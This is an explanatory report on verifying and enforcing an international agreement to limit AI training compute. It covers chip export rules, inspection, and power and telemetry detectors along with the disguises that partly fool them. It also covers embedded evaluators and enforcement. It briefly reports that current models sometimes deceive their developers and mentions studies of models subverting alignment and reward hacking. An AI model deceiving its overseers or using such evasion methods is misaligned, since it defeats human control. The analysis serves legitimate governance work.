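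BIS tightened some controls earlier in 2026. Under a rule of 15 January, companies that want to sell certain chips to China must have an independent laboratory test every shipment and must list any remote users in China and seven other places (Federal Register, 2026). On 31 May, BIS clarified that exporters need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). However, the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

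The new rule deals directly with renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

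BIS measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. This is 47 times MIRI's limit. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, so the rule would do little to enforce a training limit as low as MIRI's. But it would make it much harder to rent the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier model requires.

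BIS seems to have learned from earlier evasions. It adds up the computing power of data centres that share work, so customers cannot evade the rule by splitting an order between them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about any prohibited use. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are also exempt, so somebody has to verify that a customer who claims to be running one really is.

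The new rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission from BIS to start using them to provide restricted access. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. An international agreement would have to do something similar with existing chips, but BIS relies largely on records that data centres keep about their own customers, and inspectors on the premises would be harder to deceive.

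The rule also targets countries where chips are likely to be diverted. Exporters need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters and the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. It describes new restrictions on factories, which in many cases need a licence to transfer advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised their designer. An agreement could use the same approach to keep unregistered designs out of TSMC's factories. Malaysia seems to be moving towards its own register. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

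The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it did not think it already had that authority. It now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along. A data-centre owner could challenge this in court. An agreement would need national laws that clearly cover the use of chips as well as their sale.

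The Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule. That matters for tracking because Chinese companies have little reason to report their chips' locations truthfully if Washington will use the information to take the chips away. Under an agreement that applied equally to both countries, companies that reported honestly could at least keep using their chips for permitted work.

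After only a few weeks, nobody can tell how well the November rule works. Earlier experience suggests that unilateral controls can make chips more expensive and harder to get in China, but cannot account for anything close to 99.9% of them. An agreement would give inspectors access to factories, sales records and data centres in both countries, so it should do considerably better. It is hard to say how much better, since no government has tried it.

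### Whether the stock is already too large

Some people would register only new chips, because the stock has been growing so fast that existing chips will be a small share of it within a few years, and searching the world for them would be expensive and intrusive. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share. The existing chips would remain just as useful to a violator even if companies built another billion. If the existing stock is about 45 million H100-equivalents, that is 2,500 times the 18,000 chips in the breakout example.

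Without a supply of new chips, a hidden stock would gradually shrink as old ones broke down. But better training methods could more than make up for this. If each year 10% of the hidden chips failed and the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds, the remaining chips could achieve 2.7 times as much as the year before. The hidden stock would become less dangerous only if research on better methods slowed a great deal.

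Inspectors may not need to find 99.9% of the chips, which would answer the more difficult objection, that no search could find that share of so many. A thousand owners with 18 forgotten chips each are not a serious threat unless someone brings the chips together. Inspectors could begin with the few hundred largest data centres, then watch for what a big hidden project needs, such as power, cooling and skilled staff. Smuggled chips would matter mainly if large numbers of them arrived in the same place.

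This would not stop a government that set aside 20,000 chips before the census and falsified its records. It could power them from a military base and threaten anyone who talked. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they realise how much is at stake. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would have to find such a site within months, and neither country can be sure its agencies could.

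Governments could reduce the risk by dismantling chips and factories instead of monitoring them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to break the agreement. They nevertheless prefer to keep the chips, so that people can go on using existing AI, and to rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. A compromise would be to replace ordinary chips with ones that can only run approved models, but governments would still have to find the old chips.

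Governments would benefit from starting to count chips early, whatever they decide about limits. Factories could register new chips, and companies could declare the ones they already have, without anyone having to slow AI development. At the recent rate of growth, a year's delay would add about twice as many chips as exist today to the number that inspectors have to trace.

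## Checking what the chips and the researchers are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owners use them for. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model, and most owners have good commercial reasons to keep their software secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must confirm both that the declared work is what the owner claims and that no undeclared work is going on. Undeclared work could take place in the spare capacity of a known data centre or in a hidden one, which inspectors would have to find when they search for chips.

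### How an inspection would work

For a large data centre at a known location, the methods that researchers have proposed fit together roughly like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed.
2. The owner logs every large job, including its purpose, the chips it used and how long it took.
3. Meters and other devices record power use or network traffic, and inspectors compare the recordings with the log.
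4. Inspectors pick parts of the declared jobs at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust.
5. Inspectors add up the confirmed jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the last step compute accounting. It gives

unexplained compute = chips × operations per chip per second × seconds − compute in confirmed jobs

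At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. An owner who could hide a tenth of that work could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within the month. If inspectors could account for 99% of the work, reaching the limit with hidden work would take ten months, and the much larger run in the breakout example, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 400 years. But 1% of the world's chips, working together, could finish that larger run in about a month, assuming a world stock of 45 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors therefore need an accurate total for each site and some way to stop sites from pooling their spare capacity.

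| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness | What the owner exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Does not show the computation | Layout of the site | Usable now |
| Limits on outside connections | Whether chips could join a large run elsewhere | Small runs remain possible | Cabling | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
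| Power meter on the building | Whether most chips are training in step | False alarms from similar loads | How busy the site is | Tested in simulation |
| Readings from the chips | Whether a chip is probably training | Owner may alter the readings | Power and memory use | Tested on up to eight chips at once |
| Network taps and processors beside the chip | Whether traffic or memory matches the declared job | Both sides must trust the device | Possibly the model and data | Mostly proposed |
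| Security features on the chip | Which software ran | Both sides must trust the chipmaker | Little, unless the security fails | Basic versions on sale |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job is genuine | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Model, data and code, inside that data centre | Proposed |

### Visits and cables

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now. But inspection is labour-intensive, and inspectors who come a few times a year cannot know what happened between visits. The survey cites an auditing framework whose strictest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The experts who designed the framework did not yet consider that level feasible.

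Inspectors who control the cabling can make a large training run impractical without seeing any software. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange enormous amounts of data to update its weights, whereas a chatbot only has to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

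If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, the chips have to exchange 200 gigabytes at a time. One exchange would take more than five hours over a link that carries ten megabytes a second, whereas chips in an ordinary training run make an exchange about once a second. The slow link could still carry well over a million words every second, so chatbot users would hardly notice the limit, though a service that generates video might need a faster link.

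This is one of the more practical ideas, since it requires physical access but no access to code. However, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months. Researchers are also getting better at training models over slow connections, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification in general. The limit would have to tighten as these training methods improve.

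### Power and other physical signs

While training a large model, all the chips compute at once and draw a lot of power, then exchange results and draw less, repeating this cycle about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review written for power engineers, describes training as a steady industrial load that can keep thousands of chips near full power for months. Power demand from inference varies randomly because it depends on when customers send requests.

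Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm using a meter that the chips' owner would not control, placed on the power supply of a whole building. The rhythm drifts during a run because each step waits for the slowest chip and chips sometimes overheat, so they adapted a sonar method for tracking a tone as its pitch changes. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms for 1% of inference.

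A false-alarm rate of 1% every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Watching for a whole day lets inspectors set a much stricter standard. At a rate of 0.1% per day, 300 data centres would together produce about one false alarm every three days, few enough for an inspectorate to investigate.

The group also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but inspectors would still catch at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%, so a five-month run would take about ten to 18 months. That delay would help an inspectorate even if it missed the run at first.

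These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. Their method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms, and training without one could go undetected. A power meter also cannot distinguish an approved training run from a prohibited one, so it would be most useful at sites that have declared that they only run inference.

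Inspectors could get more detail from the chips themselves. Nvidia's chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and several other readings every second. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings to build a program that detects training. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including 421 attempts to disguise training, and improved the disguises and the detector in turn over five rounds. The detector was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest cases.

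Even with the high overall figure, inspectors would have a lot of work, because the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless jobs. If ten of 1,000 jobs in a data centre were prohibited training, the detector would flag nearly all ten along with about 30 harmless ones, so about three out of four flags would be false. Inspectors would have to investigate a flagged job further before accusing a government.

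Companies can share the readings fairly easily because they contain no weights, training data or code. A cloud provider can use them to monitor its tenants. But because the owner controls the equipment that produces the readings, a foreign government would first need assurance that the owner could not stop or falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume such protection exists, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined state.

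### Devices beside the chip and features on it

An inspectorate needs more direct access to the data to identify the specific job a chip is running than to identify only the kind of job. One option is a network tap, which copies the traffic between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues think some versions could work with existing chips, while the strongest would require new hardware around the chips.

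Both governments would have to trust the tap and its processor, which is difficult if one of them built the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint the traffic into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a large amount of data, and in practice nobody can change the data without changing the number. If an owner has to hand over fingerprints as the traffic passes, it cannot later pass off different data as the original traffic. The fingerprints are raw evidence for other checks, but they do not help find computers that the owner never declared.

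Another proposal is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, where it could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, according to the American think tank IFP, most of the promising verification technologies still did not exist as working prototypes.

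Manufacturers could also build the checks into AI chips. Some chips already won't start with unapproved software, or shield a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. With better versions of these features, a chip could keep a reliable record of its own work. Baker and colleagues think this might eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But China would have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Owners might also have to replace chips that are too easy to tamper with, which would take years and be very expensive.

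### Running part of a job again

The most direct way to confirm a declared training run is to repeat part of it. During the run, the owner regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and gives inspectors its digital fingerprint. Inspectors later choose a stretch between two checkpoints. A trusted data centre loads the first checkpoint, trains the model on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the second. If they match, the chips probably did what the owner said during that stretch.

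Inspectors only need a small sample. If the owner falsified a share f of the stretches and inspectors check k of them at random,

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If an owner falsified 5% of the stretches, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a run of 10,000 stretches, that means repeating 0.6% of the run. If the owner falsified only 1%, the same chance of detection would take about 300 checks, or 3% of the run.

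Two computers that repeat the same calculation can get slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to allow small differences without making it possible to cheat. They also need to recognise declared jobs that someone has designed to pass the test while hiding something else. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Because repeating declared work can't reveal work the owner left out of the log, they would combine it with power measurements and compute accounting.

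The trusted data centre is probably the largest obstacle. It would hold models, data and code from competing companies and rival states, all of which would have to trust it not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". IFP describes a related idea in which a trusted AI system reads the sensitive material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. But today's models sometimes deceive their own developers, so the two governments would need good reasons to trust the system's report.

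### What is ready now

The think tank IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants the US government and industry to build shared test equipment, since a modern rack of AI chips can cost more than $3 million. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The next step would be a pilot data centre where inspectors could verify everything.

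Such trials would be very useful, because the conditions in the published tests are very different from real ones. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their report is a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about an early agreement anyway, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Physical inspection works better for a halt than for pacing. Inspectors can check fairly easily that a building's chips are switched off, or that slow outside connections confine them to inference and small jobs. It is much harder to confirm that thousands of chips are doing permitted safety research and no prohibited capabilities research. IFP warns that without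 better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Governments that want pacing therefore have more reason to invest in verification technology than those that want a halt.

Technical methods are weakest where the work is small or spread out. A short experiment is hard to pick out from a data centre's ordinary jobs, and a run divided among many sites may look harmless at each one. Developers can also improve a model by improving the software around it, with little or no training. Inspectors can find more of this work by monitoring smaller sites and comparing records between them, but they will not find all of it.

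### Whether inspection would leak secrets

Companies regard their training methods and model weights as some of their most valuable property, and armed forces and intelligence services may use the same kinds of chip for secret work. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival's inspectors into the places where this work is done. Theft of a model would reduce its developer's profits, and it could also give a country outside the agreement a frontier system that it could not have trained.

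How much a check reveals depends on the method. A power meter shows roughly how busy a building is and perhaps whether a model is being trained there, which a foreign intelligence service may partly know already. Re-running part of a job requires the model's weights. An agreement could start with the less revealing measurements and allow closer checks only when something looks inconsistent. The trusted data centre could be small, have no outside connections, and release only a yes or no. Each side could also take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to look for hidden transmitters before installing the rest.

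The measurements that reveal the fewest secrets are also easier to fool, so governments cannot have both perfect secrecy and perfect verification and will have to decide how much of each to give up. Secret military computing is the hardest case. The parties could allow each other a few closed sites with a fixed number of chips, small enough that even a violation there would leave others time to react. Based on the earlier breakout calculation, a cautious negotiator would keep the total across a country's closed sites below about 18,000 chips.

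Refusing inspections would not keep these secrets safe either, since a determined foreign government may be able to steal them anyway. If inspectors insisted on better security as a condition of the agreement, some companies could leak less than they do now.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People inside a company can read messages and ask questions to find out whether it took its safety tests seriously, or whether its researchers used a new model to design the next one during a waiting period. Sensors cannot detect either. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He wants them to check training methods as well as finished models, and to report incidents. Companies may know about many incidents that outsiders never hear about. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents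 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Anthropic took in its first embedded team in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

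METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some of its evidence because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, but that evaluators can examine this evidence on the public's behalf.

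OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, whose work is narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
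- Transluce is spending six weeks on site to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models while they train.

OpenAI gives each group the resources it considers necessary for the task, which can include source code, training data and unreleased models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but argues that they are not getting the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI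 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

These arrangements improve on testing finished models from outside, but a treaty would need evaluators whom both governments accept, with a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. At present, the companies choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence, and they can decide not to renew the arrangement. The Chinese government would have no particular reason to believe an American non-profit's report on an American company, and the US government would be at least as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator's report on a Chinese company.

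Inspectors would also have to see more. Under MIRI's agreement, they would check that approved training runs use only methods from an agreed list, since a new method would suggest that someone had done prohibited research. METR could hardly do that at Anthropic today, because it isn't allowed to see the models' architecture. But architecture is the kind of secret a company would least want a rival's government to learn.

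### Interviews and whistleblowers

Checks on people matter most for a ban on research, since sensors would miss much of it. Scher and colleagues believe such a ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They propose intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes to check that those people are not working on prohibited topics.

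Interviewing researchers would take a manageable number of inspectors. If 20,000 researchers each met with a pair of inspectors for two hours a year, the interviews would take 80,000 hours of inspectors' time, or about 50 full-time jobs, not counting preparation and translation. Inspectors could compare the answers of people on the same team, and ask why a well-known expert had stopped publishing or moved to a remote city. But a loyal employee with a rehearsed story might get through an interview easily. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, and warn that governments could abuse it.

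Whistleblowers can be effective because one is enough. If each of n people on a secret project independently has a chance p of reporting it during a year,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 people with a 1% chance each, the result is 87%. It falls to 18% if there are only 20 people, or if each of the 200 has a 0.1% chance. A government would choose its most loyal scientists for a secret project, watch them closely and perhaps threaten their families, so the lower figures may be more realistic for a secret state project than for a company.

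Baker and colleagues suggest narrowly defined programmes in which employees report violations to inspectors rather than the public, which would protect the employees better and reveal fewer unrelated secrets. Routine private interviews would also help, because employees could report something without having to ask for a meeting. OpenAI's current rule on employee conversations would be a poor model, because inspectors should be able to use an accusation without the accused company confirming it. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers by law as part of wider rules on transparency in AI research, but an American law would not protect anyone in China.

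All these checks become weaker as AI takes over more of the research. A project that once needed 200 people might manage with 20, and AI assistants could let many people not counted in MIRI's estimate do work that used to require rare skills. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of research, but might be extremely hard for more capable ones. A government planning a violation could train a model without that restriction or remove it from an existing one.

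National intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission, so they could start work before the technical methods are ready. IFP expects them to play a large part in any early agreement. However, an agency that finds a violation may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, and other countries may not believe the claim without it.

### Whether monitoring would help authoritarian governments

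A government that wants to control its population could use a system for tracking chips, inspecting company records and questioning scientists about their work. Officials might use a ban on AI research as a pretext to silence a critic, or give friendly companies access to computing power while denying it to others. An international agreement could make such practices look respectable, because the government could claim to be meeting its obligations.

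Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

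The first part of this reply is strong if superintelligence is close. It is much weaker if superintelligence is decades away or impossible, because people would then accept the surveillance without preventing any harm. The American precedents are not very comforting either, since many people already object to that surveillance. Multilateral control could help in some cases. If chips could be switched off remotely, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve a shutdown, so that no single government could disable its opponents' computers. But foreign inspectors are unlikely to protect a Chinese scientist from the Chinese police.

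The risk also depends on how many people the rules affect. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would affect a limited number of large organisations but not universities or small companies. MIRI's agreement would cover individual researchers and groups of more than 16 chips. Someone who worries about both superintelligence and state power might therefore accept a few years of monitoring at the largest data centres but oppose a research ban that could last decades.

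## Responding to violations

Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to respond to it. The right response depends on whether they face an accident, a secret breach or an open withdrawal, and they may have to act before they know which it is.

### Accidents, breaches and withdrawals

Some violations will be accidents. A company might miscount its chips, or a training run might pass the limit because an engineer configured it wrongly. Researchers might stumble on a prohibited method while working on something else. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up a secure system for reporting such discoveries and keeping them from spreading. After an accident, the government responsible should tell the others (perhaps through the US-China incident channel), delete any model that exceeded the limit, and let inspectors find out what went wrong. If it does all this,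 punishing it heavily would be a mistake, because that would give it good reason to hide the next accident.

A government caught in a deliberate breach will probably call it an accident too, so other countries will learn more from its behaviour than from its explanation. If it admits inspectors the same day and hands over the chips, they lose little by accepting the excuse. If it stalls, they should assume the breach was deliberate. A secret project is especially dangerous just after its discovery, because the government behind it may rush to finish before anyone can intervene. Other countries should have their response ready before they accuse it.

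When a country openly withdraws, the others know what has happened but may have very little time to respond. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the withdrawing country would have to give up its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. It could still face military action if it later tried to build superintelligence.

A government that has decided to leave a treaty may ignore the notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would withdraw the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice during a crisis in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and has kept its nuclear weapons programme despite UN sanctions since then.

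### The ladder of responses

MIRI's draft has a series of increasingly severe responses. The deadlines below come from the draft, while the other times are rough estimates.

| Response | Who decides | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | The explanation may be false |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | The US or China can block it |
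| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | Executive Council | Days, if the violator cooperates | The violator may refuse |
| Export bans | Individual governments, if the Council has not acted | Weeks to impose, months or years to take effect | The violator keeps the chips it has |
| Financial and trade sanctions | Individual governments, possibly at the Council's request | Months or years to take effect | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
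| Disruption of the project | Any party, with a review by the Council | Hours to months | The violator may retaliate |

The consultation period is short by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, gives a government ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues shortened this to five days and say that may still be too long.

A challenge inspection would follow if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Officials could watch the site during the 24 hours before access and search any person or vehicle that left. This should prevent a government from moving thousands of chips out unnoticed, though the government could still erase the chips' memory within minutes. Both sides would approve the inspectors in advance, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

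The consensus rule is a serious flaw, because it would let the United States or China prevent any challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI agreement could give the United States and China the same right to inspect each other, and the annual maximum would limit harassment.

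If the Council finds a violation, it can suspend some of the benefits of membership. The main benefit is permission to run large groups of chips under supervision, so the Council might order a country to accept closer monitoring or to give up some of its hardware. This would work well against a company whose government cooperates. If the government itself is the violator, it may refuse to let inspectors in.

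Export bans take longer to have an effect. A country with 100,000 chips could finish the training run from the earlier breakout example in about five months without importing anything. A ban would stop it from replacing broken chips or getting its lithography machines serviced, which would matter more in a project that took several years. A ban would matter most to a country that did not yet have many chips.

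General economic sanctions are also slow. The European Union's embargo on Iranian oil took full effect in July 2012, and Iran accepted the first limits on its nuclear programme 16 months later. A government would be unlikely to abandon a five-month AI project because of losses that would mostly come after the project had finished. Sanctions are more useful as a deterrent, so governments have to agree on them beforehand and make the threat believable.

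As a last resort, parties could take what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which could include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. Any party could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

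Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action anyway if they felt sufficiently threatened, so it is better to write down the rules. They point to the cyberweapon Stuxnet, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and to the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. But the legal basis is questionable, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run comes close to one. Parties to the agreement could consent to the rules in advance, but a country that had never signed would very likely regard the bombing of its data centre as an act of war.

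### Whether enforcement clauses matter

The largest review of the evidence suggests that leaving the penalties vague would be a mistake, even though it would make the treaty easier for governments to sign. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 could be combined statistically, giving 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

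The studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect / standard error

If a treaty had no effect, Z would fall between about −2 and 2 roughly 95% of the time. This scale makes different kinds of results comparable, but it measures how sure one can be of an effect more than how much the treaty helped. A tiny effect can have a high Z if the data set is very large.

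Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with child labour increasing afterwards. A trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, had one of the largest effects in reducing child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

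Of four treaty design features, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results outside trade and finance. The other three were complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Poirier told Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that he counts a treaty as having an enforcement mechanism if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence. The team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it had the results, according to its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. This makes it less likely that the team noticed a chance pattern and came up with an explanation afterward.

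The finding about oversight seems discouraging for an AI agreement, which would depend heavily on inspectors. But governments can't penalise a violation they haven't detected, so a reasonable interpretation is that inspection achieves little unless governments also fear the consequences of an inspector's report. The review also found that treaties negotiated by only a few countries tended to do better, which favours MIRI's small council over a conference of nearly 200 states.

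The evidence has important limits. Governments may accept strict penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so penalties can seem to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, but even careful researchers cannot observe how the same countries would have behaved without the treaty. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including most of the American-Soviet arms control agreements, which are probably the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

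An average for all security treaties can also hide a success, and the NPT may be one. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 attempts to separate the treaty's influence from such motives, with conflicting results. Governments are unlikely to have better statistics on an AI treaty before they must decide whether to sign one.

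### What happened to the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an unusually clever enforcement clause. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. This lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

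If inspectors suspected secret work at an undeclared site, they and Iran had 14 days to agree on access. After that, a commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The maximum of 24 days was tolerable because traces of uranium can remain in a building for years. It would be far too long for an AI project, which can delete its files in minutes. With good methods and 100,000 chips, such a project might need only 36 days for the whole training run.

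The sanctions could return automatically through a procedure called snapback. A participant that believed Iran was in serious breach could notify the UN Security Council after about five weeks of consultations. The old UN sanctions would come back 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

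The clause did not provide for a withdrawal by the United States. The United States left in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. It then reimposed sanctions and threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. European governments objected, but most large European companies left Iran to protect their American business. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand.

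Iran suffered badly from these sanctions but did not give in. It kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them one by one. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In July 2024, the American secretary of state put its breakout time at one or two weeks. The agreement was meant to lengthen that time, so the United States had left itself much worse off by punishing Iran while it was complying.

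In 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback, but nearly all members of the Security Council said it had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger it until 28 August 2025, partly because they still hoped to save what remained of the deal, and snapback would end it. The UN sanctions returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first broke the limits. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

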